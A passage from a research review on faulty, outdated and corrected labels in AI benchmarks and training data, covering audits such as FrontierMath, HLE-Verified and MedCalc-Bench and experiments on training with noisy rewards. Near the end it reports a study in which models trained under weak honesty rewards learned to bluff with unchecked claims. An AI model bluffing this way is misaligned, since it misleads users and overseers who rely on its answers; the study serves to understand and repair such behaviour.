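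The later audit found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The remaining 57% equals the share that models had already solved by October 2025. Models may therefore have solved nearly every sound problem by then, though some of the 165 they solved were probably faulty problems on which a model still matched the key. The best single run at that time scored 29%. If all its correct answers were on sound problems, it solved about half of them.

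Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models score higher on version 2 and that the rankings are similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led at release, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. The formula predicts this pattern. The benchmark's designers wanted problems that nobody could guess, and Besiroglu and colleagues put the chance of a correct guess below 1%. This low chance keeps w close to zero for most kinds of error, so the faults lowered every model's score by a similar proportion.

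Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one. The post attributes most of the rise to the corrections, and says the old benchmark had penalised correct answers.

The corrections are barely enough to account for a rise of that size. The old score corresponds to 17 correct answers out of 48 private problems, and the new one to about 30 out of 41. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so the corrections could have added at most 12 correct answers, and only if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards. The two scores also come from different reports, so a different run or setting may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5's original answers to the corrected problems were not necessarily right either, because if a problem statement was faulty, the model had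 been answering a different question.

### Grading the same answers again

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a smaller repair, made in January 2026 to one Tier 4 problem. Because the fault was in the grading program, Epoch AI could regrade the models' earlier answers, and it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly.

Another problem was misstated, so the old answers were unusable. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Leaving out the other models saved money and probably made little difference, but it meant that only the higher-scoring models could gain the problem's value of about 2 points.

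Grading the same answers against a corrected key isolates the effect of the key. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, did this with benchmarks in which models apply written rules to individual cases. In RuleArena Tax, for example, models calculate how much tax someone owes. One line of the tax form requires subtracting one number from another and entering zero if the result is negative. The program that generated the answer key did not change negative results to zero. In one case it carried forward −$1,090, so the key recorded a refund of $387 when the correct answer was a payment of $703.

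Restoring that line changed 27 of the 300 answer keys and narrowed the gap between the models compared. All 27 errors came from a single faulty instruction, so they were systematic and penalised any model that followed the form.

Errors in grading programs can distort scores more than wrong labels do. Xiao and Cai found that the grader for a set of 96 tax questions in the LegalBench benchmark deleted decimal points from answers, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. Correcting the grader, without changing any labels, raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

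Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found similar faults in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark cut off each reply at the first line break, which left the model Qwen3.6 with empty answers. The model's score rose by 85.9 points when the researchers fixed the settings. They then ran all the benchmarks with a common set of prompts and grading rules, and nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. Comparisons of old and new scores can therefore mislead if a benchmark's maintainers change the grader and the labels in the same update.

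### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) rechecked all of them. The researchers work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those they tested.

Outside experts first judged each item's question, answer and explanation. AI models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed all the evidence and accepted 668 items unchanged. For items that looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, AI models suggested others and checked the results, and in-house experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised items.

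The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because the experts disagreed, or because settling the answer required unstated assumptions or specialist knowledge the team lacked. Zhai and colleagues published these items with a note on the kind of expert who could resolve each one. This group is the closest equivalent in these audits to a laboratory's class of uncertain variants. The uncertain items were concentrated in fields such as engineering and the humanities, while reviewers could usually decide whether an answer was right in mathematics and biology.

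Many of the faults were plain errors. One item asked about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. If the same model plays both roles, it should accept every proposal. The answer key gave an acceptance rate below 1, which reflects tiny numerical differences between the computing routines for the two roles rather than the theory. A medical item placed the cause of complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye in the wrong part of the brainstem.

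Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which isn't scored, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong keys. The scores give a better estimate of r, the share of items whose question or answer changed. A model's score rise across the whole benchmark should equal r times its rise on those items. For five of the seven models in the paper's results, this gives an r of 26%.

| Model | All items, old | All items, revised | Revised items, old | Revised items, new |
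|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These scores cover the text-only questions. Zhai and colleagues summarise the average gain as 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek gained slightly more. (The gains in their text differ from those in their results table by up to 0.7 points.)

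The old scores on the revised items effectively measure w, and they range from 8% to 20%, far above FrontierMath's guessing rate. Some of the old keys were probably right answers to badly worded questions, and some wrong keys may reflect mistakes that models also make. With r at 26%, the spread in w made a difference of about 3 points between the models with the highest and lowest w.

It was too little to change the ranking. The two leaders were only 1.5 points apart, but they matched the old keys about equally often. Other gaps shrank. DeepSeek trailed Qwen by 5.1 points before the revision and by 1.8 after it. GPT-5.2 scored highest on the repaired items and cut Gemini's lead from 7.1 points to 4.9.

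The revision also changed how overconfident the models appeared. Zhai and colleagues measured the gap between each model's stated confidence in its answers and its actual success rate. On the revised items, this calibration error fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2. Much of the apparent overconfidence was confidence in correct answers that the old key had marked wrong.

Grok scored 43% on the repaired items but, by the same arithmetic, only about 24% on the rest, while Gemini scored almost the same on both. The repaired items may be easier for weaker models, and the rest include the 689 uncertain items, where many answer keys could be wrong. But AI models also proposed some of the repairs, so the new keys may be biased toward the answers that models tend to give.

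### Finding wrong labels from models' answers

Checking every item by hand is expensive, so some audits first look for items where models disagree with the answer key. Land and Bikel did this with 114 models' answers to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's properties from the same set of answers.

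On a sound item, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. On a mislabelled item the pattern can reverse, because stronger models are more likely to find the true answer and be marked wrong. Land and Bikel describe each item with a curve:

chance of matching the key = c + (d − c) × σ(s(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and s is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the chance of a match is close to c for very weak models and close to d for very strong ones.

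The researchers first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items that behaved normally, so that faulty items would not distort the scale. They then fitted every item's curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. When d is 0, the curve slopes downward, meaning that more able models are less likely to match the labelled answer. An item looks mislabelled if the downward curve fits the models' answers better.

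The method flagged 874 items. Of the 200 most suspicious, excluding those with no clear best answer, 95% were mislabelled. A much simpler rule, which ranked items by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer other than the key, reached 91.5%. Most of the useful signal therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the key, and the more elaborate method improves on the simple rule modestly.

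However, the 95% depends on another AI model, GPT-5.4, which assessed whether the labels were wrong after seeing the judgments of several strong models. If those models all make the same mistake, they will reject a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may agree with them.

### Why flagged items don't give an error rate

Berriche and colleagues also used disagreement to find wrong labels, flagging 1,140 cybersecurity questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of them, confirming 238 label errors (23.8%) and classifying 653 flags as false alarms. Berriche and colleagues note that 23.8% is the error rate among the flagged questions checked, not the benchmarks as a whole.

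The eight benchmarks contain 48,662 questions, so the confirmed errors are about 0.5% of the total. The true rate could be far higher, because nobody checked the questions on which models agreed with the key. If most models have learned the same wrong answer as the key, the question isn't flagged. Such errors inflate scores, while the errors found by an audit that starts from disagreement mostly lower them.

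To estimate an overall rate, auditors need to know how many errors remain among the items they didn't flag:

error rate = share flagged × share of flags that are right + share not flagged × share of those that are wrong

Land and Bikel's figures allow a rough estimate of the overall share of faulty items, because they collected GPT-5.4's judgments on unflagged items too. Their method flagged 4.6% of the items in the final analysis, and 81% of those were mislabelled or had no clear best answer. The same was true of 3% of the unflagged items. Together these faulty items make up about 6.6% of all items, and the method had not flagged nearly half of them.

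An AI model still made the verdicts, and for one expert-written benchmark the researchers assumed that every label was correct. A firmer estimate would need human experts to check a random sample of unflagged items, and those experts would have to be skilled enough to avoid the problem that affected FrontierMath's early reviews.

Some labeling errors can be found without running a model. Xiao and Cai found identical items with opposite labels in PolicyGuardBench, where models judge whether an AI agent has broken a policy. Any consistent set of answers must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels (about 0.5%) in one version of the test set. This is a minimum count of wrong labels only if the labels are meant to follow from what the model sees, and it doesn't show which of the conflicting labels are wrong.

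### An AI auditor for 168 benchmarks

The largest of these audits, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents to examine 34,285 benchmark tasks. One agent collected the files for each task and put them in a standard format. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looked for problems with the instructions, software environment and grading, citing evidence for each problem and rating its severity.

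It reported at least one major problem in 25.7% of tasks. A task might require the model to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed, or the grader might reject a correct program because its output lacks a final line break. These problems go beyond wrong answer keys, so 25.7% shouldn't be used as r in the formula.

The rate was 13% in mathematics and 14% in coding, but 42% in both medicine and safety. The low rate for mathematics may partly reflect the method. An agent can fairly easily notice vague instructions by reading a task, but it has to solve a hard problem to find out that the listed answer is wrong.

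Human reviewers checked 56 of the major problems the auditor reported in well-known benchmarks and fully agreed with 73%, or 91% if partial agreement counts. A version of the auditor that could also read records of earlier attempts missed seven of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently listed to fix. The auditor flagged both of the tasks that OpenAI named as unreliable when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs.

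Wang and colleagues then removed the flagged tasks and recalculated the scores. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank.

Part of any such rise is automatic, because removing tasks that models tend to fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. An auditor that can see which attempts failed may also look for faults in the tasks to excuse the failures. Wang and colleagues tested for this statistically and concluded that failures had not driven the extra findings. Another useful check would be to remove an equal number of sound tasks of similar difficulty. Repairing the tasks and rerunning the models, as Epoch AI did for FrontierMath, would be better still, because it shows whether the models can do the repaired tasks.

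### Answers that were right once

The audits so far mostly concern answers that were wrong from the start. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) looks for answers that have gone out of date. SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, gives China as the most populous country, but the correct answer is now India.

The researchers took five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge and picked out the questions whose answers can change over time. A search system then looked up the current answers online. The "dataset drift score" is the share of these questions on which the benchmark's answer key differs from the current answer. The "evaluation misleading rate" is the share of these questions on which a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong because it doesn't match the key.

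| Benchmark | Released | Outdated keys | Current answers marked wrong, across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9% to 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8% to 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10% to 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8% to 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11% to 22% |

All these percentages refer to time-sensitive questions only, so the share of outdated keys in a whole benchmark is lower.

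The figures for outdated keys are probably too high. When people checked a sample of the search system's answers, about one in ten didn't match the evidence it had found. BoolQ's figure of 64% is especially hard to believe. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so the truth would have to have reversed for 64% of them, and even a system that answered at random would disagree with the key only about half the time. The oldest benchmark isn't the most outdated, so age alone explains little of the variation.

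BoolQ also shows that whether an answer key is outdated can depend on what the benchmark tests. Each question comes with a passage. Without the passage, one Qwen model agreed with current facts slightly more often than with the key. With the passage, it agreed with the key more often, by 12 points. Jiang and colleagues say the old text pulls the model toward obsolete answers. But if the benchmark tests reading comprehension, the old key is still correct.

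Outdated keys are more likely than random errors to reorder models, because w depends on what a model has learned. A model trained mostly on older text will match an old key, while one that has learned the newer fact will lose the point. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models lose more points this way, but general knowledge explains their results better than release date does, since a model must have learned the current answer to be penalised for it. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B came out in the same month, yet GPT-4o-mini gave current answers that the TriviaQA key marked wrong on 20% of questions, compared with 12% for Llama.

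### Mistakes and changes in expert opinion

Nearly all the revisions in these audits correct mistakes.

| Audit | What it mostly found | Cause of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Faulty problems and answers | Mistakes |
| Zhai and colleagues | Wrong answers, garbled notation, missing information | Mistakes |
| Land and Bikel | Poor labelling rules, inherited errors, items with no single best answer | Mistakes, or new criteria if the old rule was deliberate |
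| Wang and colleagues | Unclear instructions, unfair tests, missing software | Mostly mistakes |
| Xiao and Cai | Faulty reference programs and graders | Mistakes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Facts that changed after release | Changes in the world |

None of these audits measures how often experts change their minds about an answer that was reasonable at the time. In medicine, a benchmark might reward a model for recommending a treatment that later guidelines advise against. In a dataset of abusive posts, a word that annotators once considered harmless might since have become an insult. Such labels are the closest parallel to a genetic variant that a laboratory reclassifies because of new evidence or new rules.

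Some answers counted as mistakes may have been correct when they were written. A reviewer who sees that a medical answer conflicts with current guidelines will probably mark it wrong without checking what the guidelines said when the question was written. The high error rate that Wang and colleagues found in medical benchmarks therefore doesn't show how many answers were correct until the guidelines changed. Zhai and colleagues did separately classify questions that later theory had invalidated, and this was not the most common question fault in any subject. But HLE was new when they checked it, so few of its answers had had time to go out of date.

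The distinction affects how often a benchmark needs checking. Once mathematicians have correctly repaired a FrontierMath problem, the answer will stay right, but a medical answer key that is correct today may need another review after the next guidelines come out. These audits can't show how soon, because they compare a benchmark with only one corrected version of itself. To estimate how quickly correct labels become outdated, researchers would need to record the date and grounds of each label and have experts judge the same items again at intervals. Invitae's records allowed this kind of estimate for genetic variants.

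## Experiments on training with wrong and corrected labels

Wrong labels harm training most when they all push a model in the same direction. Scattered errors partly cancel out, and some models have learned nearly as well with 30% of their labels wrong as with none. A change in expert consensus would probably leave errors that push in the same direction, but this is an inference. The experiments used mistakes, random errors and models' own wrong answers, not labels that experts had accepted for good reasons and later revised.

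### How an old key trains an old answer

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model often answers the same question several times. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. A popular algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) then compares each answer with the others in its group. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, give the formula for an answer's "advantage", which determines how hard a training step pushes the model toward that answer or away from it:

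advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose experts have revised the answer to a medical question. The model answers it eight times, giving the revised answer six times and the old one twice. Under the old key, the group has two rewards of 1 and six of 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each outdated answer gets a normalized reward of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or +1.73, and each revised answer gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. Under the revised key, these values have the same sizes but opposite signs.

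| | Advantage under the old key | Advantage under the revised key |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two outdated answers | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| Each of the six revised answers | −0.58 | +0.58 |

The model was already giving the revised answer three times out of four, and a training step that uses the old answer key makes that answer less likely. The rarer the rewarded answer is, the larger its advantage. If only one of the eight answers had been the outdated one, its advantage would have been +2.65. Some versions of the algorithm don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

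An old label has no such effect if the model never gives the old answer. All eight rewards are then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Yang and colleagues call a wrong label "inactive" if the model can't produce it and "active" if it can. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 800 maths problems with each kind of error. Before training, its average score on six maths benchmarks was 24.8%. With 90% of the labels wrong, the score rose to 36.2% after training on inactive errors and fell to 21.7% after training on active ones. The gap was 6 points with 10% of labels wrong and less than 1 point with 50% wrong. This uneven pattern suggests that chance explains some of the differences between runs.

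An outdated answer is likely to be active, because models learn from years of text in which people treated it as correct.

### Random flips and concentrated revisions

A reward model learns from pairs of replies, and a similar calculation shows when wrong labels mislead it. Suppose that people applying current standards prefer reply A to reply B with probability p, and that a random share e of the recorded preferences is the wrong way round. The dataset then shows A as the winner at a rate of

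(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

The first term counts correctly recorded wins for A, and the second counts wins for B misrecorded as wins for A. As on a two-option test with wrong keys, A stays ahead as long as e is below one half, but its lead shrinks to 1 − 2e times its true size. If p is 80% and e is 20%, the recorded rate is 68%. With enough pairs, the reward model still learns to score A higher.

A revision can reverse the order because the errors it reveals are concentrated in one kind of item. Suppose 5% of a dataset's pairs concern a particular treatment, and new evidence reverses which advice is better. Only 5% of the labels are wrong, but e is 1 for that treatment, so the formula gives 1 − p and the true rate of 80% appears as 20%. A reward model that can recognise the topic will learn to score the outdated advice higher. The developer may not notice, because the reward model's accuracy on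 the whole dataset falls by at most 5 points.

Collecting new judgments doesn't solve the problem until they outnumber the old ones. With 700 old comparisons about the treatment and 300 new ones, e is 0.7 and the better advice wins only 38% of the recorded comparisons. A developer also has to find the old labels and flip or remove them.

### Correcting MedCalc-Bench

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of corrected labels. It examines MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions that each give a patient's notes and ask for a medical score, such as one for bleeding risk. The benchmark's makers had used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from the notes, and had calculated the scores with scripts.

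Both steps produced errors. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein. One script double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. One question asked for a correction that applies when blood sugar is high, although the patient's was low. A faulty script can affect every question about the same score, so some of the errors were systematic.

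Ye and colleagues relabelled the benchmark in three phases. In Phase 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web for the scoring rules and checked each of the 1,047 test labels five times against the patient's notes and the original working. The researchers counted a label as a likely error if at least four of the five runs found a mistake in it, which gave 279 likely errors (26.6%). A physician reviewed seven of these and agreed with Gemini on all of them.

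In Phase 2, the same AI model calculated the scores without seeing the original labels or working, or answered that the notes didn't allow a calculation. The researchers accepted a new label if at least four of five runs agreed, with a small allowance for near misses. 887 test questions met that standard. The new label differed from the original by more than 5% on 220 of them, and for another 66 the new label was that the notes didn't allow a calculation. Together these 286 questions make up 27.3% of the whole test set.

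In Phase 3, three physicians divided up 50 of the most contested questions and worked out the answers without seeing either label. The new labels matched their answers on 37 questions and the original labels on 10.

Ye and colleagues describe the 27% as a minimum because it leaves out the 160 questions on which the AI runs disagreed, but it isn't a firm lower limit. The physicians agreed with the original label on a fifth of the contested questions. If that held for all 286 suspected errors, about 229 would be real, or 22% of the test set. Errors among the 160 unresolved questions could raise that figure. The five runs also came from one AI model, which could make the same mistake every time, and only one physician answered each question. An error rate of more than a fifth is still well supported.

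The faulty original labels made leading AI models look much worse than they were. Four of them scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 questions under those labels. Their scores rose by 16 to 23 points when Ye and colleagues graded the same answers against the new labels. Some of that rise may reflect tendencies that AI models share, since the new labels came mostly from an AI model with web search and a calculator program, and the tested models had similar tools.

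To test how the labels affected training, the researchers then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions with the same settings, rewarding one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Both began with 28% accuracy on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 points.

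This is good evidence that correcting labels can improve a model, but 13.5 points is probably more than a developer should expect. Ye and colleagues chose the 50 questions because the two sets of labels disagreed about them. On all 887 questions the gap was 8.7 points, but the researchers graded both copies against labels made the same way as the second copy's training labels. On three other medical test sets, two of them later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the advantage was only about 1 point. The study's confidence interval for the main result, 10.6 to 16.6 points, also looks too narrow for a test on 50 questions, where 13.5 points is about seven answers.

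Part of the gain may come from learning when to decline. Only the new labels rewarded a model for answering that the notes were insufficient. Questions with insufficient notes make up 7.4% of the 887, so learning to decline them could explain up to 7.4 of the 8.7 points. A model that declines to invent a bleeding risk is safer to use, but that is a different improvement from calculating the risk more accurately.

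### The dispute over noisy labels

Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels harm training. Some earlier experiments suggested that a model could learn maths almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data from one of these experiments and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking program sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format.

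Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these and compared it with a copy trained on correct labels. The same model had produced the wrong answers earlier, so they were active labels in Yang and colleagues' terms. The copy trained on wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for presenting its answers in the required format. When half the labels were wrong, five algorithms meant to make training more stable, including one designed for wrong labels, failed to close the gap with clean data.

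Zhu and Kang also studied errors that people had made in BIRD, a dataset for training models to turn ordinary questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its training items by hand and corrected 372. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version and tested them on a separate set of corrected questions.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results. The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles, and replaced some of the correct labels with each model's own most frequent wrong answer.

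| Experiment | Share of labels wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang, maths | 10% | Accuracy 1.5% lower than with correct labels |
| Zhu and Kang, maths | 100% | 8.5% to 10% lower |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | 62% | 5.7% to 12.1% lower |
| Rahman and colleagues, most settings | Up to 30% | Close to results with correct labels |
| Rahman and colleagues, Qwen on maths and science | Up to 70% | Models still improved |
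| Rahman and colleagues, Llama on maths and science, and Qwen on graph puzzles | 50% or more | Clear decline |

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The 8.5% to 10% losses come from training with every label wrong, and the loss was small when only a tenth were wrong. The results also depend on the model. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama earned nearly the same training reward on maths whatever the share of wrong labels, which suggests that it was memorising answers. After they trained a Llama model on 52 billion tokens of maths text and then on worked solutions, it was much more resistant to wrong labels and could improve even when 70% of them were wrong.

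The experiments partly disagree. In the one by Yang and colleagues, even inactive errors lowered the average score, which fell from 44.5% to 38.7% as the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 30%. They used 800 problems, whereas Rahman and colleagues usually used 2,048, so a shortage of correct examples may partly explain the difference.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical, legal and financial tasks, using cheap or expensive AI graders to mark the answers against written criteria. Models trained with two low-cost choices of grader scored, on average, 1 and 3 points below those trained with the best grader. The largest gap was 6.2 points, on a set of medical questions. The smallest model scored lower after training with one weak grader than it had before training.

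This result offers limited reassurance about wrong labels. The researchers used three leading AI models as reference graders to test the trained models, but training with them would have cost too much, so the experiment compares imperfect graders with each other, not with correct labels. The written criteria also stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of carefully applying an obsolete medical guideline, which is a different problem from a cheap grader that may apply a current one carelessly.

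### Errors that share a direction

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a possible way to reconcile these findings. A training step combines the effects of many questions into one change to the model's parameters. In the three models tested, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. The labels on other questions can therefore outweigh one wrong label.

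The effect of wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the model in the same direction. If wrong labels on different questions push it in unrelated directions, their combined push grows only with the square root of the number of questions in a batch. Correct labels tend to share a direction, so their combined push grows almost in proportion to the number of questions. With 100 times as many questions, the push from correct labels becomes about 100 times as strong, and the push from wrong labels about 10 times as strong. If the errors share a direction, their push grows as fast as the push from correct labels, and a larger batch doesn't help.

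Wilson and colleagues show that in a large batch, the misdirected part of the step approaches the following size, relative to the step that correct labels would have produced:

ε × (size of errors ÷ size of correct pushes) × √(alignment of errors ÷ alignment of correct pushes)

Here ε is the share of questions with wrong labels, and alignment measures how much the pushes from different questions point the same way. If the errors have no alignment, the expression is zero no matter how many labels are wrong.

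They tested the idea on one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one version they flipped some of the rewards at random. In the other they flipped about the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct. The table compares the direction of the resulting training step with the direction under correct rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative value means that the step moves the model away from what correct rewards would teach. (Estimates can slightly exceed 1 by chance.)

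| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips kept the step's direction the same and only multiplied its size by 1 − 2e, as in the calculation for preference pairs. The length rule introduced the same number of errors but ruined the step.

This helps to explain why random errors can be nearly harmless. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which random errors in up to 20% of code-test results lowered scores by about 1 point. It may also explain why a grader's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well it trains a model. On the medical tasks, GPT-oss 20B agreed with the reference graders more often than Grok 4.20 did, yet the model it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the one trained by Grok. Perhaps GPT-oss 20B's errors leaned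 more in the same direction, but the researchers didn't test which errors caused the difference.

The theory doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. Zhu and Kang used models' own wrong answers in maths, as did Rahman and colleagues, so the contrast between scattered and aligned errors doesn't obviously account for the difference between their findings. The share of wrong labels probably matters more, because when every label is wrong, there are no correct labels to outweigh the errors.

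Most of the evidence from Wilson and colleagues also concerns single training steps, and small errors can add up over a run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with correct labels and, separately, with a majority vote, which treats the model's own most common answer as correct. The steps pointed in almost the same direction. Yet over 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's most common answer on a standard maths test rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct labels, but only to 77.2% with majority votes. Doubling the batch size for majority voting didn't close the gap.

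A change in expert consensus resembles the length rule more than the random flips. If a guideline lowers the blood pressure at which doctors should start treatment, every old label for a patient between the two thresholds becomes wrong, always toward too little treatment. Genetic revisions can also lean one way. At least four in five of the uncertain variants that large laboratories resolved turned out to be benign or likely benign, so an AI model trained on the old classes would probably learn to call too many harmless variants uncertain.

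A revision to one isolated fact may do little harm to the rest of what a model learns, but it can still reverse the model's answer about that fact. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a mathematical result by Rad and colleagues showing that an imperfect checker reverses learning when it accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. An outdated answer key meets that condition on the affected question because it always accepts the old answer and never the revised one. Averaged over the whole dataset, the same key could still accept a much larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

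### Wrong preferences in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, has 160,800 training pairs of chatbot replies. In each pair, a person chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for labels that clashed with those on similar conversations. They showed an AI model one similar labelled pair at a time and measured how much each one changed the model's confidence in the human choice.

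They selected the 8,500 pairs with the most unusual results. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each one with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and found a real contradiction in 41% of cases. The process identified 3,873 pairs with apparently wrong labels, including some where people had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

Those pairs are 2.4% of the training data, but the true share of wrong labels could be much higher or lower. Gemini judged 14.9% of a random sample of pairs to be wrongly labelled, which would mean about 24,000 wrong labels across the whole dataset. But Gemini may flag too many labels. In a similar audit of the test data, it reported 191 errors. At least two of three AI judges agreed on 118 of these, and all three agreed on only 38. No people relabelled the pairs. Some labels may also have been reasonable by the original raters' standards, in which case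 correcting them means adopting new criteria.

To test the effect of the wrong labels, Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a chatbot from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. The trained model favored the reply labelled as better in 71% of a sample of clean pairs but in only 41% of the pairs with apparently wrong labels, although it had trained on both. It tended to learn the opposite of the wrong labels, presumably because similar pairs with correct labels outnumbered them.

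After a change of consensus, most labels would be outdated. The few labels that raters had made under the new standard would differ from neighbouring labels, and an audit of this kind could flag them as errors. Auditors would need the date of each label, or the criteria behind it, to tell an early sign of a revision from a mistake.

### Repairing a trained model

The simplest repair is to correct the labels and retrain the model from scratch. Song and colleagues did this with HH-RLHF, flipping 2,890 labels and deleting 974 pairs in which both replies were faulty. The retrained model's accuracy on a corrected test set rose from 69.18% to 69.77%, or about 50 more correct choices out of 8,486. A version trained after deleting nearly all the unusual pairs, without asking Gemini about them, reached 69.71%. Correcting labels one by one therefore improved accuracy only slightly more than deletion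 did, at least in these single training runs. One would expect small gains if the model had already learned to disregard many of the wrong labels.

They also tried a repair that takes less compute than full retraining. Starting from a model that had completed 1,000 training steps on the original data, they trained it for another 254 steps with either the original or the repaired labels, five times each. They tested all ten models on pairs whose test labels Gemini had reversed. Every model that finished on repaired labels beat every model that finished on the originals, by an average of 3.6 points. A late correction can change a model's preferences without full retraining, but the experiment doesn't show whether the correction removes the whole effect of the first 1,000 steps.

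Reinforcement learning can fail to correct a model that has learned the old key's answer too thoroughly. Suppose the model now gives the outdated answer in all eight attempts at a question. Under the revised key every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the *revised* label has become inactive. The developer would have to introduce the new answer some other way, for example by training the model directly on worked solutions.

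Bottman and Oblomkov provide evidence that an earlier reward can still affect a model's behavior after the reward changes. Their models could earn a reward by giving an honest answer with proof or by bluffing with an unchecked claim. Some models that trained first under a reward that strongly favored honesty, then under one that favored it less, stayed at least 67% honest. Models that trained under the second reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and reached at most 47% by the end of training. Changing an answer key partway through training may likewise produce a different model from one trained on the new key from the start. The work also gives some hope for repair, because in one setting the researchers could still read the correct answer from the internal activity of models that had learned to bluff.

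Labels can also be corrected during training. Yang and colleagues replaced a label with the model's own most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had stayed the same over time. With half the labels actively wrong, this raised the average maths score from 35.5% to 41.9%. The method works when the model is learning the right answers despite errors in the labels. After the ground truth itself is revised, however, the model's most stable answer might be the outdated one, and the method would then replace the new label with the old one.

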